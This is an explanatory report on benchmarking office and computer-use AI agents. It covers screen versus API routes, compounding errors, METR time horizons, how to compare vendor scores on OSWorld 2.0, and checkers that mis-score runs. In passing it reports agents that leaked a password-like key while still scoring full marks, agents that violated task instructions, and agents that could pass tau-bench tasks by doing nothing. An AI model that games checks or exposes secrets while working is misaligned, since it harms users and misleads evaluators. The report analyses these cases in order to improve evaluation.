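Agents' Last Exam covers the widest range of professions. Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned these into tests with checkable results. For example, editing a running cheetah into footage of another race is a suitable task, but applying a colour filter is too small. A design for a machine part can score zero if it would make the cutting tool collide with something, however good the rest of the design is.

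Sun and colleagues divided the public tasks into three overlapping levels of difficulty. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. Business and legal tasks were among the areas where the leading models scored higher, with average partial scores of roughly 50% to 55%.

The team also examined the failures of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.7, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents that lacked specialist knowledge tended to write a quick script when they should have opened the profession's usual software. About a third of the public tasks mainly require a program with a graphical interface, but most agents made little use of the screen.

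### Using the screen or commanding the software directly

Business software can often be used either through the screen, as people do, or through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the software accepts from other programs. To order a laptop through the screen, an agent has to find the catalogue, open the item, fill in a form and press the button. Through an API, it may be able to send one message with the item, quantity and recipient. The agent then doesn't have to read screenshots, but it can do only what the API allows.

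*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared how the same model performed with a browser, a set of ready-made tools, or a terminal in which it could write its own API commands. The 729 test tasks were in ServiceNow, GitLab and the business-management program ERPNext. The ServiceNow and GitLab tasks came from WorkArena and WebArena, benchmarks designed for browser agents.

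One task is to order an iPad Pro. The agent with ready-made tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead. The browser agent reached the right page but misread its layout and never completed the order. The terminal agent sent several faulty commands, corrected them and placed the order at about a tenth of the cost of the browser agent's attempt.

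The browser was better for a task in which an administrator has to act as another user. This takes two clicks on screen. The terminal agent found what looked like the right command and got a reply indicating success, but nothing changed because ServiceNow keeps this setting in the browser session.

These differences don't show up in the averages. With Claude Opus 4.6, the browser agent completed 79.9% of all the tasks at an average cost of $3.97 per task, and the terminal agent completed 78.7% at $1.22. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 330 ServiceNow tasks, the terminal agent solved 55 that the browser agent failed and failed 51 that the browser agent solved. At least one of the two succeeded on 89% of the tasks, compared with less than 74% for either alone.

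A model's failure to complete a task through the screen is therefore weak evidence that it can't do the work, and failure with a particular set of tools can be just as misleading. Opus 4.6 completed only 39.2% of the tasks with the ready-made tools, largely because the tools didn't cover what the tasks required. Results were worst on ServiceNow, which had 83 narrow tools, and best on ERPNext, which had seven general ones. A company whose agent can't place orders should first check whether it has a tool for ordering.

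*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that work through the screen with agents limited to text commands on 440 desktop tasks, using the same goals, starting files and checks for both. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best text-command agent completed 48.2%. The available commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checkpoints. When the researchers added the missing commands, the text-command agent's score rose to 69.3%. They used information from the checkers to decide what to add, so 69.3% is an upper limit, and a company should expect less from a new set of tools.

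In that comparison, Zhou and colleagues also put the command agents at a disadvantage by barring them from editing files with their own code, which an office agent could normally do. Even so, the best command agent led the best screen agent on text documents, at 64.1% to 53.9%. The screen agent was well ahead on presentations, at 78.1% to 46.9%.

Speed is another reason to prefer commands. On 343 tasks suited to both methods, *OpenComputer* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds with commands and 622 seconds through the screen. Its success rate with commands was 67.2%, below the 75.2% GPT-5.4 achieved through the screen.

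The difference in success may be shrinking as models get better at using screens. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, found in November that Gemini Flash models' scores through the two routes differed by no more than four points. But they tested navigation and image-marking tasks, which have little in common with invoice work.

An agent that can use both direct tools and the screen has to choose well between them. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites an extended version of OSWorld in which even strong models used the direct tools on only 36.3% of tasks. In the ServiceNow comparison, adding a browser to the terminal didn't help Sonnet 4.6, which took 30 to 50 browser actions to filter lists that a few commands could have filtered. The stronger Opus 4.6 improved from 79.1% to 83.0%. A sensible default is to use an API where it covers the job and the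 agent has permission, and the screen for the rest.

Giving an agent direct access through APIs doesn't make a hard workflow easy. Opus 4.7 completed 3.8% of SaaS-Bench tasks through a browser and 9.9% of AutomationBench tasks through APIs. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but both benchmarks required the agent to find the right records and understand what the business wanted done with them.

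### Beyond OSWorld 2.0, and short of a real office

OSWorld 2.0 has only one task with an expense system and one with a customer database. The benchmarks in this section add hundreds of tasks in such software. They also show that agents can lose track of a workflow even when they don't have to read screenshots.

Agents that do well on general desktop software can still do poorly on business systems. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 tasks in the customer-management software Salesforce. Agents built on open models that had done well on OSWorld completed less than 5% of the tasks, while the best methods using closed models reached 39%. Those models are now old, but a buyer should still ask for results on the type of software their company uses.

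All these tests are tidier than real office work. AutomationBench includes decoy records, but each of its tasks has a solution. The projects in APEX-Agents contain every file the agent needs. In a real office, a customer list may have three entries for the same company, each partly right, and nobody may know which one the finance team uses.

Access is also simpler than at work. SaaS-Bench gives the agent working passwords, and AutomationBench doesn't require it to log in. At work, a login can expire halfway through a task, or the agent may be allowed to prepare a payment but not to approve it. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests part of this. It starts each task with a failed request that the agent must diagnose before continuing, and it scores login and error recovery separately.

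The agent is also usually the only one changing the data. SaaS-Bench restores its applications to the same starting state before every attempt, and nobody else edits the records while the agent works. The colleagues in TheAgentCompany can answer questions, but they don't change an invoice the agent has just read. In an accounts department, someone might pay that invoice by hand while the agent is still filling in the form, and an agent that doesn't check again would pay it a second time.

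## How errors add up over a long workflow

The longer a workflow is, the more chances an agent has to make a mistake that ruins it. A simple formula shows how fast the risk of failure could grow. The formula's assumptions don't hold for real agents, but benchmark results show fairly clearly where those assumptions are wrong.

### The simplest model

Suppose an agent gets each of a workflow's n steps right with probability p. If the steps are independent and the agent can't repair a mistake, its chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, and its chance of getting the whole workflow right is p^n.

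An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 30-step task 74% of the time and a 318-step task 4% of the time. The average task takes roughly 30 steps in the original OSWorld and roughly 318 steps for Claude Opus 4.7 in *OSWORLD 2.0*.

A 50% chance of completing all 318 steps requires a success rate of 0.9978 per step (the 318th root of 0.5). A 90% chance requires 0.99967 (the 318th root of 0.9).

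| Success per step | Errors | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 74% | 4% |
| 99.78% | 1 in 460 | 94% | 50% |
| 99.967% | 1 in 3,000 | 99% | 90% |

The formula appears to fit OSWorld well. When OSWorld 2.0 launched, the leading models scored between 79% and 83% on the original OSWorld. At the same error rate per step, they would finish 8% to 14% of tasks that take 318 steps, and Opus 4.7 finished 13.9%.

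The match is mostly luck. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld. On OSWorld 2.0, it averaged 191 actions per task when it took them one at a time and 482 when it could batch them. The formula predicts completion rates of 32% and 6%, but the actual rates were 18.5% and 20.6%. According to the formula, taking two and a half times as many actions should have eliminated most of the model's successes, but its completion rate did not fall. Some of the extra actions may have been checks and corrections, which make a task longer and success more likely.

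### Repairs, critical steps and hard tasks

Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes. The chance that a step leaves a lasting error then falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r), so in this model repairing half of all mistakes has the same effect as making half as many. With p at 99% and 318 steps, repairing half the mistakes raises the completion rate from 4% to 20%, and repairing four fifths raises it to 53%.

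Older models were bad at correcting their mistakes. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, read samples of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although half of its failures came from giving up too early. The agents tested at the launch of OSWorld 2.0 still rarely corrected their mistakes.

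Steps also differ in importance. An agent that scrolls too far through a policy can scroll back, but entering the wrong hotel total can ruin the claim. In the airline tasks of tau2-bench, about one action in six changed the database. If one step in six were critical here too, a 318-step workflow would have 53 critical steps, and an agent with a 99% chance of getting each one right would finish 59% of the time. The share in desktop work is unknown, and an agent can do lasting damage just by misreading a figure.

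Success can also depend almost entirely on a single decision. If an agent has a 50% chance of recognizing that an accounting program has separate customer types for companies and people, and does everything else perfectly, it will succeed half the time whether the job has 30 steps or 300.

The formula's most serious fault is that it uses the same p for every task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 workflows of 318 steps each. It gets 99.99% of steps right on 20 easy workflows and 98% right on the other 80, for an average of 98.4%. With that average as p, the formula predicts that the agent will finish fewer than one of the 100 workflows. The agent would actually finish about 19, nearly all of them easy ones.

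In practice, an AI model's repeated attempts at the same task often all succeed or all fail. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's records of 26 models attempting 228 software tasks several times each. If a model's chance of success depended only on the task's length, its attempts at a task would have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%.

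METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin toss, six attempts would all have had the same result only 3% of the time. The same pattern appears in tests that report pass^k.

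### Testing independence on OSWorld 2.0

The checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0 allow a more direct test. Each task has about 27 of them, and the best agent at launch, Opus 4.8 with batched actions, had an average partial score of 54.8%. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with that probability, its chance of passing all 27 would have been 0.548^27, or about one in 11 million. It would almost certainly have finished none of the 108 tasks, but it finished about 22 of them (20.6%).

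The partial score is weighted, so the agent may have passed more or fewer than 54.8% of the checkpoints. But the weighting can't explain why the results don't fit the assumption that checkpoints are independent. Even an agent that passed 80% of the checkpoints independently would finish only 0.2% of the tasks. To finish 20.6% of the tasks under that assumption, it would have to pass 94% of the checkpoints, far more than a partial score of 54.8% suggests.

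The agent's successes were therefore concentrated in certain tasks. The finished tasks contributed 20.6 points of the 54.8-point average, so the unfinished ones must have averaged about 43%. GPT-5.5 also scored zero on 19% of its runs, and Opus 4.7 on 31%. If the checkpoints were independent, a score of zero would be about as unlikely as a perfect score.

This is partly because some tasks are easier than others. Checkpoints within a task also depend on one another. For example, an agent's choice of supplier may determine whether it passes or fails the checks on the name, the address and the payment.

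This is fairly good news for anyone who hopes to use these agents, because an agent with a mediocre average can still do a group of workflows well. But the result isn't evidence that agents repair their mistakes, since clustering alone could produce it, as in the example of the 100 workflows, where the agent repaired nothing.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Step counts are an imperfect measure of a task's length because agents choose how many steps to take. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a person. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

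The original study by Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took people 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing financial trades took eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the team averaged their successful times using the geometric mean. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times.

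The team fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one minute to two changes the exponent as much as going from one hour to two.

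According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), an agent's log-odds of success fell by about 0.6 on average each time task length doubled. At that rate, an agent that completes half of two-hour tasks would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes a person predicts its difficulty well across METR's tasks as a whole, but hardly at all for tasks of two to 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Many single office chores take between two and 30 minutes, a range in which a longer horizon may reflect little gain in ability.

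### From a 50% chance to 99%

A business usually needs better than an even chance of success. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The model assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, however far it has got, so its chance of success is again p^n, with n counting minutes instead of steps.

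The 50% horizon, T50, then works like a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T50). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The 80% horizon is the length at which 0.5^(t/T50) = 0.8. Taking logarithms gives

t = T50 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322 × T50

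The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (T50). Replacing 0.8 with 0.99 gives 0.0145 × T50, so the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

METR's 80% horizons were shorter than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six across models. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

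The gap was wider still for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's first estimates, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of nearly 14. METR (2026) then corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the revised 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the ratio is also very uncertain.

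The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, not from a separate measurement. METR warns that better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon by flattening the curve. Some of the apparent gap between the two horizons may come from the choice of curve.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandons the assumption of a constant hazard (an unchanging risk of failure) and accepts that the risk falls during a task. Ord changed position because of Hamilton (2026), which refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve that lets the risk change. The curve's parameter k equals 1 if the risk is constant and is below 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. It was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was 0.37 for people.

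The three curves give very different answers for reliable work. These are the results for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve, β = 0.6 | 24 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds |

Hamilton found that the logistic and Weibull curves fit the data about equally well, with each fitting seven of the 14 AI models better. Their 99% horizons differ sixfold in this example, and Ord cites a twentyfold difference. I wouldn't rely on any of the figures in the last column, but the 99% horizon is a tiny fraction of the advertised one on all three curves.

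A falling risk of failure could mean that agents settle into a task, or that people are better than agents at correcting early mistakes. It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Attempts at hard tasks tend to fail early, so those still going after an hour are mostly on easier ones. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and the clustering in both METR's data and OSWorld 2.0 makes it quite plausible.

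The OSWorld 2.0 results are also evidence against a constant hazard. GPT-5.5 finished 24% of the tasks estimated to take a person less than 45 minutes. If those tasks typically take 40 minutes, a constant hazard predicts about two successes among the 45 tasks estimated at 45 to 137 minutes, but GPT-5.5 finished eight. Its success rate collapsed on even longer tasks, but most of its failures on the shorter ones must have had causes other than length.

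### How to read a time horizon

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can do, not how long it can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, and an agent might also run all night on a task it will never complete.

The human times come from people new to the material, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a two-hour horizon covers work that an experienced employee would finish in 7 to 24 minutes.

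A time horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't carry over to office work. METR's 2025 comparison found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models read screens poorly. Models have improved a great deal since, but a manager still shouldn't apply a software figure to expense claims. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An update in November 2026 added longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

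The estimates are imprecise even for software. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was using in May 2026. Human completion times add uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

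METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Epoch AI found a far higher share of faulty tasks in the original OSWorld.

METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, entering 300 unrelated invoices is a short task, even if it takes a clerk all week. The p^n formula fits this batch better than an expense claim, because a mistake on one invoice needn't affect the next. But if a supplier's layout is confusing, the agent will probably get all of that supplier's invoices wrong.

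## What to check before comparing two scores

In September 2026, Anthropic published an OSWorld 2.0 score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI published one of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The companies used different tasks and settings, and most of Claude's lead of about five points disappears once a comparison accounts for those differences.

Before comparing two scores, a buyer can check whether they match on benchmark version and tasks, metric, step budget and effort, harness and tools, grader, number of runs, and who ran the test. Tasks and metric are a good place to start because a mismatch there is easy to spot and often rules out a direct comparison.

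### Tasks and metric

OSWorld 2.0 was released in June 2026 and again in August, with changes to both tasks and grading. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the August release's offline subset, the tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic used the August release with the benchmark team's later corrections. It also corrected the task set-up and scoring scripts itself and reported those corrections to the team.

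Such changes can move a score by more than a new model does. Steel.dev lists Anthropic's earlier result for Claude Opus 5 as 70.6%. When Anthropic reran the same model under the September conditions, it scored 75.4%. Fable 5's score rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. Comparing Fable 5.1's 77.9% with the old figure for Opus 5 gives a gain of 7.3 points, but under the same conditions the gain was 2.5 points. Anthropic warns against this comparison in its system card.

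When a developer leaves out only a few tasks, a reader can work out how much they could change the comparison. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, but the Claude result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model. OpenAI's published figures imply scores of about 64.5% for Astra and 59% for Fable. If the full set has 150 tasks, Fable would score 55.5% if it failed all nine and 61.5% if it passed them all, so Astra would lead by between three and nine points.

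The choice of metric can change which of two systems ranks higher. On OSWorld 2.0, Simular's agent Sai has a partial score of 73.0% and a full-completion rate of 28.25%. In a run by Snorkel AI, Claude Opus 5 had a lower partial score (68.3%) but a higher full-completion rate (31.4%). Reading Sai's partial score as the share of tasks it completed would overstate that share by a factor of 2.6.

The two metrics differ even more when tasks have many criteria. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, where the median task has 56 criteria, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of criteria on average but met every criterion in only 19.1% of tasks.

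Press reports often omit the metric. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, but didn't mention partial credit or the offline subset. OpenAI's table labels the figure as a partial score but doesn't give the share of tasks the model fully completed.

### Step budget, effort and harness

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores at three step budgets:

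| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, batched | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| Navigator n2, batched | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |

At 150 steps, GPT-5.5 scores more than twice as high as Opus 4.7, but at 500 they are practically tied. The smaller budget limited GPT-5.5 less because it could take several actions in one step, while Opus took one at a time. Equal step budgets make a comparison fair only if both agents batch their actions or neither does.

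Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons as it works. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a partial score of 41.5% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 33.9% at medium effort. But it finished slightly fewer tasks at maximum effort, 8.3% compared with 9.3%, a difference of one task. The maximum-effort run cost about $2,410 and the medium-effort run about $1,550. On this evidence, a company that cares only about finished tasks would have little reason to pay the extra $860.

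OpenAI reports each model's highest OSWorld 2.0 score across all effort levels, as it did for BrowseComp. A buyer who plans to use a cheaper setting needs the score for that setting.

The harness can affect a score more than the choice of model does. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests working out how unfamiliar environments behave, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness and 62.7% with a neutral one (Digital Matters, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to match real use more closely, and that neither change is specific to this test. But a 37-point gain from the harness would be much larger than the differences between most leading models on OSWorld 2.0.

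Tools also raise scores on some office skills. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% from the image alone and 86.2% when it could crop the image and run code.

The form of the input also matters. OfficeQA Pro tests whether a model can find and combine figures from old US Treasury bulletins. Databricks, which created the test, gave Claude Fable 5 images of the documents, and it scored 57.9%. Anthropic provides the extracted text instead, and reports 67.1% for Mythos 5, the version of the model with looser safeguards. The result with images is more relevant to a company whose invoices are scans.

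Safety filters also affect scores. When Anthropic's safeguards blocked a task in OSWorld 2.0, Fable 5.1 got zero for it, which probably lowered its score. In other tests, a second Claude model takes over the blocked request, so the score measures the two models together. In one set of programming runs, this happened at least once in 72% of attempts, though it affected less than 1% of the turns. Customers get the same safeguards, so leaving them on tests the product realistically, but it makes the score a poorer measure of the underlying model.

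### Grader, number of runs and interests

The standard judge for OSWorld 2.0 is Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic used the stronger Opus 4.8. Judge models award only 11.5% of the benchmark's credit, so if two judges disagreed on a tenth of that, the partial score would change by at most about one percentage point. The full-completion rate is more sensitive, because one stricter judgment can change a task from complete to failed.

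On GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents, Anthropic graded answers with Claude Opus 4.7 instead of the usual judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A judge from the same developer as the agent may share its habits and blind spots, so comparisons between Claude and its competitors would be more convincing with one or more judges from other companies.

Anthropic averaged five runs for its September results. According to Steel.dev, Google reported the best of three for Gemini 4 Argon, which inflates the score. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Agent S3 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the original OSWorld, and at that level the best of three would score about 1.3 points too high. The variation may well be larger on OSWorld 2.0, which has fewer tasks.

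Cost is one reason to run a test only once. One run of Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0 cost about $3,870, so five runs would have cost over $19,000.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a detail is missing. Sai's full-completion rate of 28.25% can't come from one run of all 108 tasks, because completing 30 would give 27.8% and completing 31 would give 28.7%. Simular must have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks.

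Most of the available results come from organisations with a stake in them. Simular co-authored the benchmark and develops Sai. Snorkel AI also co-authored the benchmark, but its runs compare other companies' models. Yutori develops Navigator n2 and supplied the model's 150- and 300-step scores for its own leaderboard. Steel.dev notes that reproductions without the benchmark authors' involvement are still rare.

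A stake in a result affects which faults people look for, even though it doesn't make the result wrong. A developer has good reason to inspect the scoring script when its model fails a task, and much less reason when the model passes. The corrections developers propose are therefore likely to raise their own scores, even if every correction is justified. This may be part of why Opus 5 gained almost five points between July and September, although the August release also changed the tasks.

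Leaderboards that collect other people's results need checking as well. Yutori lists Fable 5.1's 77.9% directly above GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% without noting that the tasks differ. Steel.dev explains the conditions for each row, but its summary gives the best full-completion rate as 32.0% when its top row has 41.7%.

### The OSWorld 2.0 scores side by side

The table applies the seven checks to the main results published since the launch. The September entries for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies' own documents, and most of the others come from Steel.dev's notes. A dash means the entry's source doesn't give the information.

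| System | Tasks | Partial / full | Steps; effort | Harness and tools | Grader | Runs | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August release, modified | 77.9% / 41.7% | 500; maximum | Screenshots, mouse, keyboard; safeguards on | Opus 4.8 | Average of 5 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | August release, modified | 75.4% / 39.6% | 500; maximum | Screenshots, mouse, keyboard | Opus 4.8 | Average of 5 | Anthropic |
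| Simular Sai | – | 73.0% / 28.25% | – | Simular's own agent | – | – | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | August, offline subset | 72.6% / – | –; best of any | Simulation of working time | – | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Before August release | 70.6% / – | 500; – | – | Opus 4.8 | Average of 5 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | August, offline subset | 70.5% / – | –; maximum | – | – | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | August, offline subset | 70.2% / – | Official settings | Official settings | Official settings | – | Benchmark team |
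| Gemini 4 Argon | August, offline subset | 69.2% / – | 500; – | Google's harness, batched | Official | Best of 3 | Google |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 68.3% / 31.4% | 500; maximum | Batched | – | – | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | August release | 66.9% / 32.0% | –; maximum | Meta's harness | – | – | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August, offline subset | 65.7% / – | –; best of any | Simulation of working time | – | – | OpenAI |
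| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 62.7% / 27.3% | 500; maximum | Batched | – | – | Snorkel AI |

Steel.dev lists no OSWorld 2.0 result for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

Only Anthropic's September results have an entry in every column, which makes them the best documented, but they come from modified tasks. OpenAI's launch table omits those scores, leaving Fable 5.1's OSWorld 2.0 entry blank and giving Opus 5's score under the official settings.

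The two leaders can be roughly compared through Opus 5, which was tested on both versions. Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Opus 5 on Anthropic's version (77.9% against 75.4%), and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4 points higher on the offline subset (72.6% against 70.2%). On this evidence, the two leaders are about equal. This assumes that a lead over Opus 5 would be similar on either set of tasks, and each lead is small enough to be partly chance, but it is still much fairer than comparing 77.9% with 72.6% directly.

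The same method helps with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose two scores differ by three points. Opus 5 leads it by 5.6 points in Snorkel's runs and by 4.5 on the offline subset, so the gap between the models is fairly stable even though both models' scores change. OpenAI reported 62.6% for Sol at launch, almost exactly Snorkel's later result, so Sol's higher score is probably due more to the offline subset or the new release than to generous scoring by a developer.

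Full-completion rates need more caution. Opus 5 completes 31.4% of tasks in the Snorkel run that Steel.dev lists, 39.6% in Anthropic's run and 44.3% on Snorkel AI's own leaderboard. A manager who relies on the highest figure could find that the model finishes less than a third of such tasks.

### Correct work marked as a failure

Two scores from identical conditions may still be misleading if the checkers give wrong verdicts. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Zihan Dong and seven co-authors examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, judged every run from its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause.

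They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases, the checker rejected a task the agent had completed. In the other seven, the task was impossible to complete as supplied.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
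| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, but the causes of failure fit how each benchmark works. WebArena often compares an agent's answer with a fixed text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one agent searching for a restaurant got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a bot check from Google. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena checks particular records and fields in ServiceNow, which leaves less room for an unexpected but correct answer.

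The agent really had failed in 122 runs. The most common cause, in 36 of them, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The agent was stuck in a plan that wasn't working in another 20 runs, violated the task's instructions in 18, and chose the wrong place or control on the screen in only nine.

These proportions may not hold for current agents, because most of the runs came from a collection published in 2025. But a company testing any agent could follow the team's suggestion and have software search the logs for repeated actions that don't change the screen. The team hasn't tested how well this works, and a slow-loading page could cause a false alarm.

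The judges often disagreed, as measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two models reached 0.71 on whether a verdict was right, but only 0.41 on why an agent had failed. The two human groups reached 0.59 on the verdicts they reviewed, and agreement between people and models ranged from 0.19 to 0.32.

Those 104 runs were unusually hard to judge, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably better. Still, individual judges considered between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts in this group wrong. The confidence interval around 15.3% accounts only for sampling error, so the true uncertainty is larger. I trust the finding that wrongly failed runs are common more than the exact percentage, and I put less weight on the breakdown of causes.

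Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 cases of correct work marked as a failure instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. A buyer who wants to check a vendor's failures should ask for the screenshots as well as the log of actions.

### Bad work marked as a success

Dong's team examined no passes, so its audit can't show whether scores are too low or too high overall. Suppose a benchmark reports a success rate s, a share a of its passes are wrong, and a share b of its failures are wrong. The true success rate is then

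s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b

If 10% of reported passes and 10% of reported failures are wrong, a reported success rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of 42%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. But a reported 90% corresponds to 82%. As agents improve, false passes matter more and false failures matter less, because a larger share of the results are passes. Research so far has concentrated on false failures.

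A false pass can occur when the checker tests less than the instruction asks for. Suppose a manager wants a budget with working formulas, but the checker tests only the totals. An agent that types in the correct numbers passes, but when the manager changes the rent, the totals don't update. A checker can also miss harm outside the requested result. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, the agent got full marks even though it published a password-like key.

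There is no good general estimate of how often this happens. An agent could pass 38% of the original tau-bench airline tasks by doing nothing, but that figure is an upper limit on how much the fault inflates scores, since capable agents rarely do nothing and would complete some of those tasks properly.

Replacing the grading script with a model judge doesn't solve the problem. In Im's tau2-bench comparison, the judge passed nearly all the conversations with forbidden database changes, so a judge can miss the errors a company cares about most. The result doesn't give the rate of false passes in ordinary use, because all of those conversations contained a violation.

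Testers can easily find the most obvious false passes by running an agent that does nothing and by giving the checker results they know to be wrong. To find the rest, someone who knows the job has to inspect a random sample of passed work. The sample needs to be reasonably large, because even if a reviewer checks 30 passes and finds nothing wrong, the share of false passes could still be as high as about 10%.

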